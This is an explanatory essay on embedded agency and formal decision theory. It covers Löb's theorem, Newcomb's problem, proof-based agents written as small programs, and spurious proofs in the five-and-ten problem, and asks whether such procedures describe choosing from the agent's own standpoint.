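# Embedded agency and the deliberator's standpoint: do formal decision procedures describe choosing from the inside?

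## What changes when an agent is part of the world it reasons about?

Decision theory studies how an agent with certain beliefs and aims should choose among the actions open to it. Most of its formal models separate the agent from the world, so that the two interact only through the agent's observations and actions. Every actual agent, however, is part of the world it reasons about. This condition is called embedded agency, and so is the research into how such an agent could choose well. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles. Demski and Garrabrant both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory behind artificial agents. They introduce the subject through two characters.

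Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows what every sequence of presses would produce in any particular game. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

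An embedded agent is part of the world it is trying to improve. It does not control that world from outside, and it is made of the same material as everything around it. Its choice of action is therefore also a fact about the world. Because the agent is smaller than the world, it cannot hold a complete model of it. It can also modify itself, so it has to consider whether the modified agent will still want what it wants now. These complications are connected. For example, a world much larger than the agent has room for a second copy of it, and with two copies it is no longer obvious where the agent's output enters the world.

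Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic. Their formal example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner developed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can generate, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer program could carry out AIXI's own calculation, so none of the environments it considers could contain AIXI.

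### Choosing without a function

Theories of choice tend to reduce to one instruction, which is to find the action a with the largest f(a), where f(a) is the value of what follows from a. Mathematicians write this as arg max f(a). If f(left) = 3 and f(right) = 7, a traveller at a fork goes right. The comparison needs both values, and both exist because a mathematical function has an output for every permitted input, including inputs that nobody will ever supply.

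Alexei has such a function, since the game has a definite response even to buttons he never presses. Emmy has only her world, which has one history. If she will in fact take the right-hand road, a complete description of that world includes what she finds on the right but not what she would find on the left. She therefore needs some other source for f before she can maximize it.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment will select exactly one action. This makes it unclear what other actions it "could have taken", and what the world would look like if a deterministic part of it did something it does not do. They judged that no satisfactory theory of reasoning about such alternatives yet existed.

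The obvious repair requires a boundary between Emmy and the rest of the world, which is hard to draw. It removes her from the description and asks how the rest of the world would respond to different actions put in her place. But if two robots run the same program on the same experiences, each could regard itself as controlling one body or both. Soares and Fallenstein also give the example of an agent that might overheat. Some actions take more computation to choose than others, and computation produces heat, so a model that represents the agent only by its final action leaves out something that affects the outcome.

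Demski and Garrabrant are interested in an agent that can know its own action because this case exposes a gap in the theory even in the easiest possible setting, where the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger pile of money. They say they are not worried that intelligent machines will have trouble because they can predict their own actions.

### The onlooker and the deliberator

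The right answer to a problem is usually clear to an onlooker. Demski and Garrabrant suspect that this is because an onlooker always has a dualistic view. A theorist describes a problem, supplies an agent, watches it do badly and supplies a different one. To swap agents this way, the theorist must already have divided the world into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole, "which is most of the work". The agent inside cannot do the same, because it cannot observe the function from its actions to outcomes. The theorist or designer who sees both agent and environment occupies the outside standpoint, while the agent occupies the deliberative standpoint as long as it is still deciding.

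Philosophers had made a related distinction long before. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard takes from Kant the idea that people can regard their actions either as natural events, to explain and predict, or as their own doing, to justify and choose. Korsgaard holds that the two views seem incongruous but do not contradict each other, because they come from two different relations people have to their actions.

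In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn applies the distinction to decision theory. The actions an agent is considering have no causes in the model that represents the agent's own deliberation, but in an observer's model of the same agent they have causes and may even be determined. Spohn considers neither perspective primary and denies that the observer's model is simply a more complete version of the agent's. To explain what people do, an observer has to take the norms of rational choice as a point of reference, and nobody can work out those norms without taking up the normative, first-person view.

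That may well be right about people explaining people. It helps less with Emmy, because the Kantian picture lets a person alternate between the two views, and she cannot fully do that. She decides by consulting her model of the world, which includes her if it is any good. She therefore takes a theoretical view of her own action while deliberating about it. But she still does not occupy the outside standpoint, because she remains part of the world when she predicts herself.

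In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, Kapitan treats the agent's sense that two or more courses of action are open as integral to deliberation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, deliberation starts from a question about what one ought to do, among alternatives that have not yet happened, and proceeds by weighing considerations for and against them from the first-person point of view.

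### When is a procedure intelligible to the agent that runs it?

A decision procedure is a fully specified method that takes a description of a situation and returns an action. Theorists mostly judge procedures by the actions they return. Soares and Fallenstein, for example, want a process that identifies the best available action, though they accept that nobody could run it. A procedure might meet that standard and still mean nothing to the agent whose choices it produces. What would make a procedure intelligible to the agent that runs it?

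Even someone who wants only good results has a reason to care whether a formal decision procedure describes choosing from the inside. Demski and Garrabrant remark that people have no trouble taking the larger sum of money, while the formal reasoners that theorists write down keep running into trouble, and they infer that human decision-making involves something theory has not yet captured. A description of choosing that no chooser could recognise may have left it out. This inference is uncertain, because people also speak grammatically by rules they cannot state, and a grammarian's account of those rules can be accurate even if it seems strange to speakers. But people deliberate knowingly and for reasons, which is not how they follow grammar, so the agent's own view of deliberation has a better claim to count as evidence.

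Intelligibility can mean several things, and three tests keep them apart. Call them following, reasons and endorsement.

One test of a procedure is whether the agent could carry out its steps using what it has available while deciding. The review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* distinguishes using decision theory to guide action from using it to assess choices or to predict and explain behaviour. Only the guiding use requires that the agent be able to reason its way to a solution. A formula that draws on facts known only to an onlooker fails the test, even if its verdicts are good. Length alone is a different problem, since a calculation that would take a thousand years may consist of ordinary steps. Demski and Garrabrant defend studying models too large to run, arguing that such models can still explain something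 about smaller ones.

The reasons test is whether the agent could see a procedure's steps as bearing on what to do. Someone can pick a restaurant by the last digit of the date, but no step in that method gives them a reason to choose that restaurant. The test is harder to apply to proofs. On one reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as arguably the better one, theoretical reasoning is also a first-person weighing of reasons, but they are reasons for belief. A proof certainly gives an agent a reason to believe its conclusion, but a decision procedure passes the test only if its conclusion also counts in favour of an action.

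The question of endorsement is whether the agent could stand by the procedure as its own way of choosing. Korsgaard allows that the strongest desire may in fact win when a person chooses. But the person deliberating thinks of herself as something over and above her desires that decides among them, and she identifies with some principle or way of choosing that she regards as expressing herself. She may count the strength of a desire as a reason, but that is different from the desire simply winning.

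The tests can give different results for the same procedure. A housing officer who allots flats by a points scheme can follow it and see that an applicant's illness counts in the applicant's favour, while thinking that the scheme's weights are unjust and don't reflect her own judgement. An investor may fully endorse a trading program whose steps she could never follow. In *Inferential transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make a similar distinction within inference, between bare transitions between thoughts, which are guided by rules built into the mind, and rich ones, which the thinker is disposed to endorse. They discuss belief, but an agent's choices can likewise be governed by a rule she doesn't endorse.

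### The logic that self-reference needs

Many procedures proposed for embedded agents are proof-based. The agent searches for proofs of what follows from each possible action and acts on what it finds. These proofs belong to a formal system, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes as a set of axioms and rules of inference, with a mechanical method for checking whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. A toy system might have the axiom "0 is even" and the rule "from 'n is even', infer 'n + 2 is even'". This system can prove in three lines that 4 is even, but it can't prove that 3 is even. The standard system for whole numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property,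 and the next number has it whenever a number does, then every number has it.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because, by elementary logic, it proves every statement.

The symbol □P means "P is provable" in a given system. For PA, □(2 + 2 = 4) is true because PA has a short proof of 2 + 2 = 4. This differs from the statement 2 + 2 = 4 itself, which is about numbers rather than proofs. But logicians can assign a code number to every formula and every proof, which turns "there is a proof of P" into a statement about numbers that PA can express. The same method lets PA express statements about computer programs. If a program halts and returns 5, its run has finitely many steps, so PA can prove that it returns 5 with a proof that follows those steps.

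Proofs about actions usually take the form "if the agent does A, the result is B", and the logician's "if" is weaker than the everyday one. This is the material conditional, written A → B, and the truth or falsity of its two parts settles its own:

| A | B | A → B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The last two rows, where the first part is false, cause the surprises. Suppose a shop stays shut on Sunday. Then "if the shop opens on Sunday, it sells bread" is true, and so is "if the shop opens on Sunday, it sells no bread". Nobody planning a shopping trip would accept both. The convention is harmless in mathematics, but when an agent reasons about actions it will not take, it uses conditionals whose first part is false.

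To prove things about its own action, a program must be able to refer to itself. Quining, a trick named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, makes this possible without an endless series of copies inside copies. Consider the instruction: *Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows it reproduces the whole instruction exactly. A program can use the same trick to reconstruct its own source code, then look for proofs about what a program with that code returns. In the examples that Demski and Garrabrant study, the agent and the world around it are two programs that refer to each other this way.

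Self-reference also limits what a system can prove. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. PA, for example, cannot prove that there is no proof in PA of 0 = 1. Set theory, a stronger system, does prove that PA is consistent, so the theorem does not make consistency unknowable.

Löb's theorem extends the result from consistency to every statement. Take the claim □P → P, "if P is provable, then P is true". Anyone who trusts PA will accept this for any P whatever, since trusting PA means believing what it proves. One would expect PA to prove it for every P as well. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, PA proves □P → P only in the trivial case where it already proves P itself. Put the other way round, if PA proves that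 a proof of P would make P true, then PA proves P. The theorem also has a version inside the system, which in symbols is

□(□P → P) → □P.

If P is "2 + 2 = 4", PA proves P, so by the truth table it trivially proves □P → P as well. If P is "0 = 1", which is false, □P → P amounts to the claim that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, or in other words that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved that claim, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem. Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Löb's theorem implies that such a sentence is provable.

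An agent that acts on what it proves can make some statements about its own conduct true by proving them. If Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove that a proof of such a statement would make it true, then by Löb's theorem PA can also prove the statement itself. *Open technical problem*, a post that looks for an easier proof of the theorem, informally compares the statement in the theorem to a self-fulfilling prophecy: if people believe that believing it would make it come true, they will believe it. Patrick LaVictoire, whose introduction to the subject was announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), writes that the theorem illustrates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. This self-reference can lead to a bad choice, since an agent choosing between five dollars and ten can end up with a valid proof that favours the five.

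### Newcomb's problem and the standard theories

Philosophers had a puzzle about an agent whose world contains a model of it long before anyone wrote programs of this sort. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard version. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already predicted the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

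| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column, which seems a decisive reason to take both. Yet nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent rates each action by the outcomes it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. It weights each outcome by its probability given the action, whether or not the action causes the outcome.

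Under causal decision theory, an agent rates each action by what it would cause. Anything the action cannot influence, such as a prediction already made, keeps the same probability whichever action the agent considers.

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed it to doing. The theory gives good results in problems like Newcomb's, though Demski and Garrabrant point out that it makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation that might arise.

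If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, an evidential reasoner values one box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and both boxes at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes one box. One box has the higher expected value at any accuracy above 50.05 per cent. A causal reasoner starts from some probability q that the million is already there. One box is then worth q × $1,000,000, and both are worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

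Those who favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem point out that one-boxers win more money. Causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. Some of them grant that someone who expects to meet the predictor would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but maintain that taking one box is still irrational once the boxes are on the table. This compromise gives one answer for the person who shapes the agent in advance and another for the agent at the moment of choice, which is nearly the distinction between the outside standpoint and the deliberative one.

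Soares and Fallenstein find the same split in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. A programmer who can alter one copy after the copying should make it defect, while a programmer writing the code that both copies will run should make it cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein hold that the agent itself, in the moment, would do better to cooperate. Updateless decision theory makes that a general rule by having the agent act on the commitment its earlier self would have made. We need the endorsement test, not just the agent's winnings, to judge whether an agent with the boxes in front of it could regard that commitment as its own reason for leaving $1,000 behind.

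## How can a deterministic program consider actions it will not take?

A deterministic program returns only one action, so to compare its options it apparently must reason from assumptions that contradict its own code. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a program that reasons this way and still chooses well.

The construction consists of two programs, world() and agent(). While computing a payoff, world() calls agent(), which returns a number representing an action. Because agent() can read the source code of both programs, it has complete information about its situation. The task is to write an agent() that makes world() return as high a payoff as possible, for many versions of world() that the programmer has never seen.

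Slepnev's agent goes through every proof up to some maximum length and collects the theorems of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U", where A is an action and U is a payoff. The double equals sign means "is equal to", and "implies" is the material conditional. The agent then returns the A from the theorem with the largest U.

The agent examines proofs about the two programs without running world(). If it ran world(), world() would call agent(), which would run world() again, and neither would finish. There are finitely many proofs below any given length, but still far too many for a real computer to check, so the construction shows what is possible in principle.

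### Newcomb's problem as a program

Let action 1 be taking the opaque box alone and action 2 be taking both boxes. Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem then comes to a few lines:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The line for box2 serves as the predictor. It calls agent() to determine what goes in the opaque box, so the prediction is always right. The last line calls agent() again to compute the payoff. Both calls return the same number, so this program can produce only two of the four payoffs in the usual table, $1,000,000 and $1,000.

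Both relevant proofs are short, and neither uses anything about how agent() works. If agent()==1, then box2 is 1,000,000 and the last line adds nothing, so world() returns 1,000,000. If agent()==2, then box2 is 0 and the last line adds 1,000, so world() returns 1,000. The agent finds both theorems, compares the two values, and returns 1.

### Why the search picks the right action

The agent might also find other theorems. If it is going to return 1, then "agent()==2" is false, so by the truth table "agent()==2 implies world()==U" is true for every U, including a billion. If the agent proved that conditional for a billion, it would take both boxes. This doesn't happen, for a reason Slepnev calls "very weird." The reason has two parts, and both assume that the formal system, say PA, is consistent.

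The first concerns the action the agent takes. By returning that action, the agent makes the "if" part of the winning theorem true, so the payoff in the theorem must be the one the agent receives. Because both programs halt, PA can prove what world() returns, and it would be inconsistent if it also proved a different figure. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a 2012 post whose title includes Slepnev's username, cousin_it, uses a similar argument to settle Newcomb's problem. Once the search is long enough to include the proof that action 1 yields $1,000,000, the winning theorem states a payoff at least that large. The agent receives that payoff, and world() returns that much only if the agent takes one box.

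The second part of the argument concerns the action the agent rejects. Suppose the search found proofs that action 2 yields $1,000 and also that it yields $2,000. Together they would prove that "agent()==2" leads to a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a few more lines would prove that action 2 yields a billion dollars. The highest payoff the search found would then be at least a billion, and by the first part of the argument the agent would receive it. This is impossible because world() never returns more than a million. The agent therefore finds only one payoff for each action, and the alternatives look to it like coherent descriptions of what would happen, even though all but one of them are impossible.

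This second part requires the search's length limit to allow for those few extra lines. PA does prove that the agent will not take both boxes, because a proof can trace the run of agent() to the end. But that run includes the whole search, so a proof that traces it is too long for the search to include.

The agent must also finish searching for proofs before it compares actions. If it stopped as soon as one action looked better, it could find an early proof that it will not take only one box, infer that taking only one box yields nothing, and take both.

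The argument guarantees the best payoff for which the agent finds a proof. If the search finds none, the program needs a default action. The guarantee also does not extend to every possible world(). A world() that inspected the agent's code or timed its calculations could single out this agent for punishment, and no agent does well against every such program.

### Why the agent cannot use this argument

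One reader of the post asked why the agent could not follow the same reasoning itself. It would find the two natural theorems, conclude that it would take one box, and then derive any statement at all from the falsehood "agent()==2".

The missing step is the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove, by Gödel's second theorem. To prove that it will return 1, the agent has to show that no other proof in its search gives a payoff above $1,000,000. If PA were inconsistent, there might be such a proof. PA can check a finite list of proofs one at a time, but a record of that check would be far longer than the proofs on the list. Adding PA's consistency as an axiom doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would then be searching in a stronger system, and the argument that its search works would have to assume that system's consistency.

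Another commenter proposed giving the agent its own policy as an axiom: if one action implies a higher payoff than a second action does, the agent does not take the second. In Newcomb's problem, the agent proves that action 1 implies $1,000,000 and action 2 implies $1,000, so it concludes from the axiom that it will not take action 2. But then "agent()==2 implies world()==1000000000" is also true, because its first part is false. This conditional gives action 2 the higher payoff, so the agent also concludes that it will not take action 1. Since it must take one of the two, its axioms are inconsistent.

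The axiom misdescribes what the agent does, because it refers to conditionals that are true, whereas the agent compares only conditionals it has proved. A reply to this proposal concluded that while an agent is working out what depends on its decision, "the decision itself should remain unknown".

The case for Slepnev's procedure can therefore be made only from the outside standpoint. Any reader who trusts PA can see that the agent will take one box and be a million dollars better off. The agent can follow every step of the search, but it cannot prove that the search will lead to a good outcome for it. If endorsing a way of choosing requires such a proof, the agent cannot endorse its own. But that requirement may be too strong, since people rely on their own reasoning without proof that it is consistent.

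### Controlling a program that has no inputs

An agent normally controls something through an input, as Alexei controls his game through the buttons. But world() is a constant program, which means it has no inputs and its output depends only on its own code. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) asks how an agent could control such a program, and whether the calls to agent() inside world() might be its inputs.

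To show that they are not, Nesov changes one line of Slepnev's program. The predictor now runs agent2(), which returns the same answer as agent() but may have completely different code. Only the last line still calls agent(). An agent that assumed it could affect the outcome only through that call would treat the prediction as fixed, as a causal decision theorist does. It would take both boxes, agent2() would return the same answer, and world() would pay $1,000.

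A proof-based agent can avoid this result because it looks for anything that follows from "agent()==1", rather than looking for itself in the code. If it can prove that agent() and agent2() return the same value, then "agent()==1" implies that agent2() also returns 1, that the opaque box is full and that world() returns 1,000,000.

This also answers an objection from a commenter on Slepnev's post, who suggested that the agent could do without proofs by replacing agent() in the code with each possible number and tabulating the results. That works just as well for the original program, but in Nesov's version, replacing the visible call leaves agent2() unchanged and gives the wrong answer.

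The method therefore avoids one of the difficulties of drawing a boundary around an embedded agent, because the agent doesn't need to be told where in the environment it is. Soares and Fallenstein apply a version of it to a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Their agent considers the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that PA proves would lead to one of them. The best outcome, worth 3, would require defecting while the other program cooperates, and PA doesn't prove that either action leads to it. PA does prove that cooperating leads to the next best outcome, worth 2, since the other program will then cooperate too, so the agent cooperates.

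The method does need a proof that the programs agree, which is a demanding requirement when they look different. *AI cooperation in practice*, an earlier post by Slepnev, describes a case where the proof exists. Two programs each search for a proof that they return the same value, and each returns 1 if it finds such a proof. If the statement that they return the same value were provable, both would return 1 and the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, provided the searches are long enough. The method is less useful when the other program's behaviour is partly random. If an opponent copies the agent's action 80 per cent of the time, there may be no definite outcome to prove.

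Nesov describes what it means for an agent to control a program whose code already fixes its output. The agent usually cannot work out in advance what that output will be or whether "agent()==1" is true, but it can make that statement true or false as it likes. Its decision also settles everything that follows from it, including what world() returns. Nesov calls this ambient control because the agent exerts it through every part of the environment whose behaviour follows from its decision.

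Control in this sense does not change what world() returns. When the agent proves that action 1 yields $1,000,000 and then takes action 1, it was true all along that world() returns 1,000,000. But world() returns that number partly because of the search that agent() carries out, so the agent's reasoning helps make the fact true rather than only discovering it.

### What "could" means here

Slepnev claims more broadly that the construction gives deterministic programs "a workable concept of 'could'". He agreed that it can be read as a formal version of Yudkowsky's earlier proposal in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008). In that proposal, "could" corresponds to a label that a planning program attaches to its options. The program marks its basic actions as reachable, and then whatever they would bring about. For example, if it can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, then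 it can break the window.

In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002), the computer scientist John McCarthy had earlier described a deterministic mechanism that chooses among options but generates them with a nondeterministic theory. Slepnev's agent instead reasons from the actual code of a deterministic world. It still has more than one option to consider because it does not learn from its search which one it will take.

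Not knowing what one will do is a weak basis for saying that one could do something else. Someone who doesn't know she is locked in a room may wonder whether to leave, but she could not leave. A comment on Slepnev's post offers a stronger condition, that an agent could do anything that only its own rationality prevents it from doing. Slepnev's agent meets this condition, because the same search would return 2 if the payoffs in world() favoured taking both boxes. The person in the room does not meet it, because she would still be locked in if she had a better reason to leave.

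This "could" applies only to the agent's own actions. Soares and Fallenstein show what happens when the same search evaluates a different program. In their example, the actions High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the program always returns Low. PA easily proves that this program does not return Med, so "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3" is true and provable, and a search that considers Med before High recommends Med. When the search evaluates the agent running it, a proof that Med yields 3 would lead the agent to take Med and get 2, which would make the proved statement false. The program that always returns Low ignores what the search finds, so nothing rules out the misleading proof.

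### True conditionals that mislead

Even for the agent's own actions, the construction doesn't settle what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. It shows that the agent gets the payoff stated in the winning theorem, but it shows that the agent would have received $1,000 by taking both boxes only in the sense that the search contains a proof of that conditional. A commenter on Slepnev's post used a small example to show why this matters.

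The example replaces the proof search with a module that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) relied on such a "mathematical intuition module" without specifying how it would work. A natural requirement is that the module not give high probability to false statements. Suppose world() returns 1000 if the agent takes action 1 and 5 if it takes action 2. The module assigns 99 per cent probability to each of two conditionals, that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that action 2 implies a payoff of 5. The agent compares 1 with 5, takes action 2 and receives 5.

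Both of the module's statements are true. Action 2 yields 5, and the statement about action 1 is true because the agent does not take action 1.

| Conditional | Follows from the code of world() alone? | True when the agent takes action 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 implies 1000 | yes | yes |
| Action 1 implies 1 | no | yes |
| Action 2 implies 5 | yes | yes |

The agent gets 995 less because of the module, even though everything the module outputs is true. The module leaves out the first conditional, which is also true, and outputs the second. The second is true only because the agent followed the module's advice, and it would have been false if the agent had taken action 1. A test that penalises only false statements would therefore not penalise the module.

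Slepnev's agent takes action 1 here. The code of world() gives it a short proof that action 1 yields 1000. To also prove that action 1 yields 1, it would first have to prove that it will not take action 1. One commenter in the discussion concluded that the distinction between truth and provability "is actually the heart of decision theory".

A module that asserted only provable statements could still mislead the agent in the same way. Once a program has halted with action 2, PA can follow its run, prove that it did not take action 1, and then prove the misleading conditional as well. Slepnev's agent is safe because its search excludes proofs long enough to retrace its own decision, and because it compares everything it finds before acting. Writing as cousin_it (2012), Slepnev later showed in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that a more selective searcher can lead an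 agent to the worse action by giving it a valid proof.

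## Why can a valid proof lead an agent to take the worse option?

An agent that does its own searching can also reach the worse action by a valid proof. In the five-and-ten problem, it may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its surroundings as two programs that refer to each other by quining:

```
def agent():
    search, up to some limit, for proofs of sentences of the form
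        "(agent()==5 implies universe()==x) and
         (agent()==10 implies universe()==y)"
        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if any proof has x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

def universe():
    if agent() == 5: return 5
    if agent() == 10: return 10
```

The agent receives the value of the bill it takes. It searches for proofs of nine sentences, one for each pair of values of x and y. Three of them imply that taking the five pays more than taking the ten. If the agent proves any of those three, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though the five is worth less and one would expect no proof to the contrary.

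### From a proof to the five

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". In the argument, we assume that P has a proof and work out what the two programs would then do.

| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The search finds a proof of P. | Supposition |
| 2 | The agent takes 5. | P has x = 5 and y = 0, so x > y. |
| 3 | The agent gets 5. | The code of universe() |
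| 4 | "If the agent takes 5, it gets 5" is true. | Both parts are true, by steps 2 and 3. |
| 5 | "The agent takes 10" is false. | The agent returns only one number, and by step 2 it is 5. |
| 6 | "If the agent takes 10, it gets 0" is true. | **Its first part is false, by step 5.** |
| 7 | P is true. | Steps 4 and 6 |

So a proof of P would make P true. The steps use only the code of the two programs and elementary logic, so they can be carried out in PA too. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P itself. If we ignore the limit on the search for now, the agent finds that proof and takes the five.

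The result becomes odd only at step 6. The conditional "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0" is true only because the agent does not take the ten. Nothing in the universe's code connects taking the ten with getting 0. PA also proves that if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10. The two conditionals do not conflict, since together they imply only that the agent does not take the ten.

P is a prediction about what the agent will do, though it looks like a comparison between two bills. If the agent took the ten, it would get 10 and P would be false. If it takes the five, P is true. Given the code, P is therefore equivalent to "the agent takes the five", and an agent that acts on a proof of P takes the five because it has proved that it will. The agent can follow each step of the proof, which gives it an excellent reason to believe P. But the fact that it will take the five does not count in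 favour of taking it, so the procedure fails the test of reasons.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. LessWrong's *Spurious Counterfactuals* describes the wider phenomenon, in which an agent rates an action too low and can prove that rating only because it is self-fulfilling. Taking the ten once would expose the error, but the low rating keeps the agent from doing so. More thought doesn't help either, because the proof contains no mistake.

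People can hold equally strange beliefs about actions they reject. Demski describes a person who knows she will take the ten, tries to imagine taking the five, and concludes that she would have to be blind. Her absurd prediction is harmless because it concerns the worse bill, while the agent's concerns the better one.

### Why the ten has no matching proof

Several readers of *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), the forum version of this part of the survey, asked why the same argument does not also prove that the agent takes the ten. Let M be the statement "if the agent takes 10 it gets 10, and if it takes 5 it gets 0", the mirror image of P. To finish the argument for M, PA would have to prove that if M has a proof, the agent takes the ten.

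But the agent takes the ten only if it finds no proof that the five is better, and a proof of M doesn't rule out such a proof. If P and M both had proofs, PA would be inconsistent, because together they imply that the agent takes neither bill. PA cannot rule this out, since it cannot prove its own consistency. So it cannot show that a proof of M would make M true, and Löb's theorem does not apply. As one of the readers worked out, the agent takes the five if it finds the right proof, but to take the ten it has to fail to find one.

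The asymmetry comes from the program, and some readers thought it made the example a cheat. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that an agent hard-coded to look for one particular sentence is not trying to maximize anything. That is a fair complaint about an agent that looks only for P, but the program above considers all nine sentences and takes the five only when a proof rates it higher. This is a recognisable, if lopsided, attempt to get more money. Another reader argued that the program's output of 5 isn't an error, since it was never written to pick the maximum. Demski replied that an agent design is supposed to do well, whatever its code specifies. A programmer who had never heard of spurious proofs might write something like this by accident, and according to Demski, someone once seriously proposed such a design.

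### The order of the search

A less lopsided agent, with no built-in preference for either bill, would look for a proof of any of the nine sentences, stop at the first it finds, and take whichever bill has the higher value in that sentence. If it tries short proofs before long ones, it takes the ten in this universe, because the honest proof is short, since it depends on only two lines of code.

In a universe that is harder to predict, the agent may not find the honest proof first. cousin_it suggests adding a long calculation just before the payment in the branch of the program that pays 10, without changing the payoffs. An honest proof has to cover this calculation to establish what the ten is worth, while a spurious proof can leave it out because it relies on the agent never reaching that branch. A longer calculation therefore lengthens the honest proof but leaves the spurious one about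 the same length. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have shorter proofs, which seems a harmless way to save time, can then find the spurious proof first.

If the long branch paid 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right action. It would win as much as an agent that had worked out what both actions were worth. The test of reasons can distinguish these two agents, even though judging their procedures by the actions they return cannot.

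When a program acts on the first proof it finds, changing the order of its search can change what it does, and therefore which theorems about it are true. Demski points out that people who build theorem provers don't usually expect this. They think of the proofs as a fixed collection, where changing the order only affects how soon each one is found, as is the case for theorems about prime numbers.

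### A proof from someone else

The 2012 example by cousin_it, who credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger of spurious proofs, separates the search from the choice. The agent receives a finished proof, checks it, and acts on it only if it is valid:

```
def world():
    if agent(searcher()) == 1: return 5
    return 10

def agent(proof):
    if proof validly shows, for some action a and payoff u, that
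        taking a yields exactly u, and
        not taking a yields at most u:
            return a
    otherwise: decide by some other method
```

Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The agent requires a proof that no other action would do better, which seems like a demanding standard. A separate program, searcher(), generates the proof, because a proof cannot be long enough to contain a full statement about an agent that takes that same proof as input. The proof can instead refer to the short program that generates it.

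Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it does not take action 1 it gets at most 5". The searcher goes through all possible proofs until it finds one of X, which it gives to the agent. If X has a proof, the agent receives it, finds it valid, takes action 1 and gets 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because its condition, that the agent does not take action 1, is false. A proof of X would therefore make X true. By Löb's theorem, X has a proof, so the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

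The agent checks proofs flawlessly here, but that protects it only against invalid ones. A searcher written for some other action could use the same construction, so whoever chooses the searcher can choose the action. cousin_it concludes that "valid mathematical arguments can make the agent choose arbitrary actions". To get good advice from a theorem prover, an agent therefore has to consider how the prover selects its theorems as well as whether they are true.

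### When an agent knows its own search order

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out how much an agent must know about its own proof search for a spurious proof to succeed. Its agents can consult an oracle that determines whether any given sentence has a proof in PA. No ordinary program could determine this for every sentence, but the oracle makes the length of proofs irrelevant, so only their order matters.

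For each action, the agent tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one the oracle confirms. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Suppose PA proves that the agent will take the five. PA then also proves that the agent will not take the ten, so every payoff for the ten becomes provable, including 0. If the agent tries 0 first, it records 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and takes the five. So if PA proves that the agent takes the five, the agent does take it, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove this.

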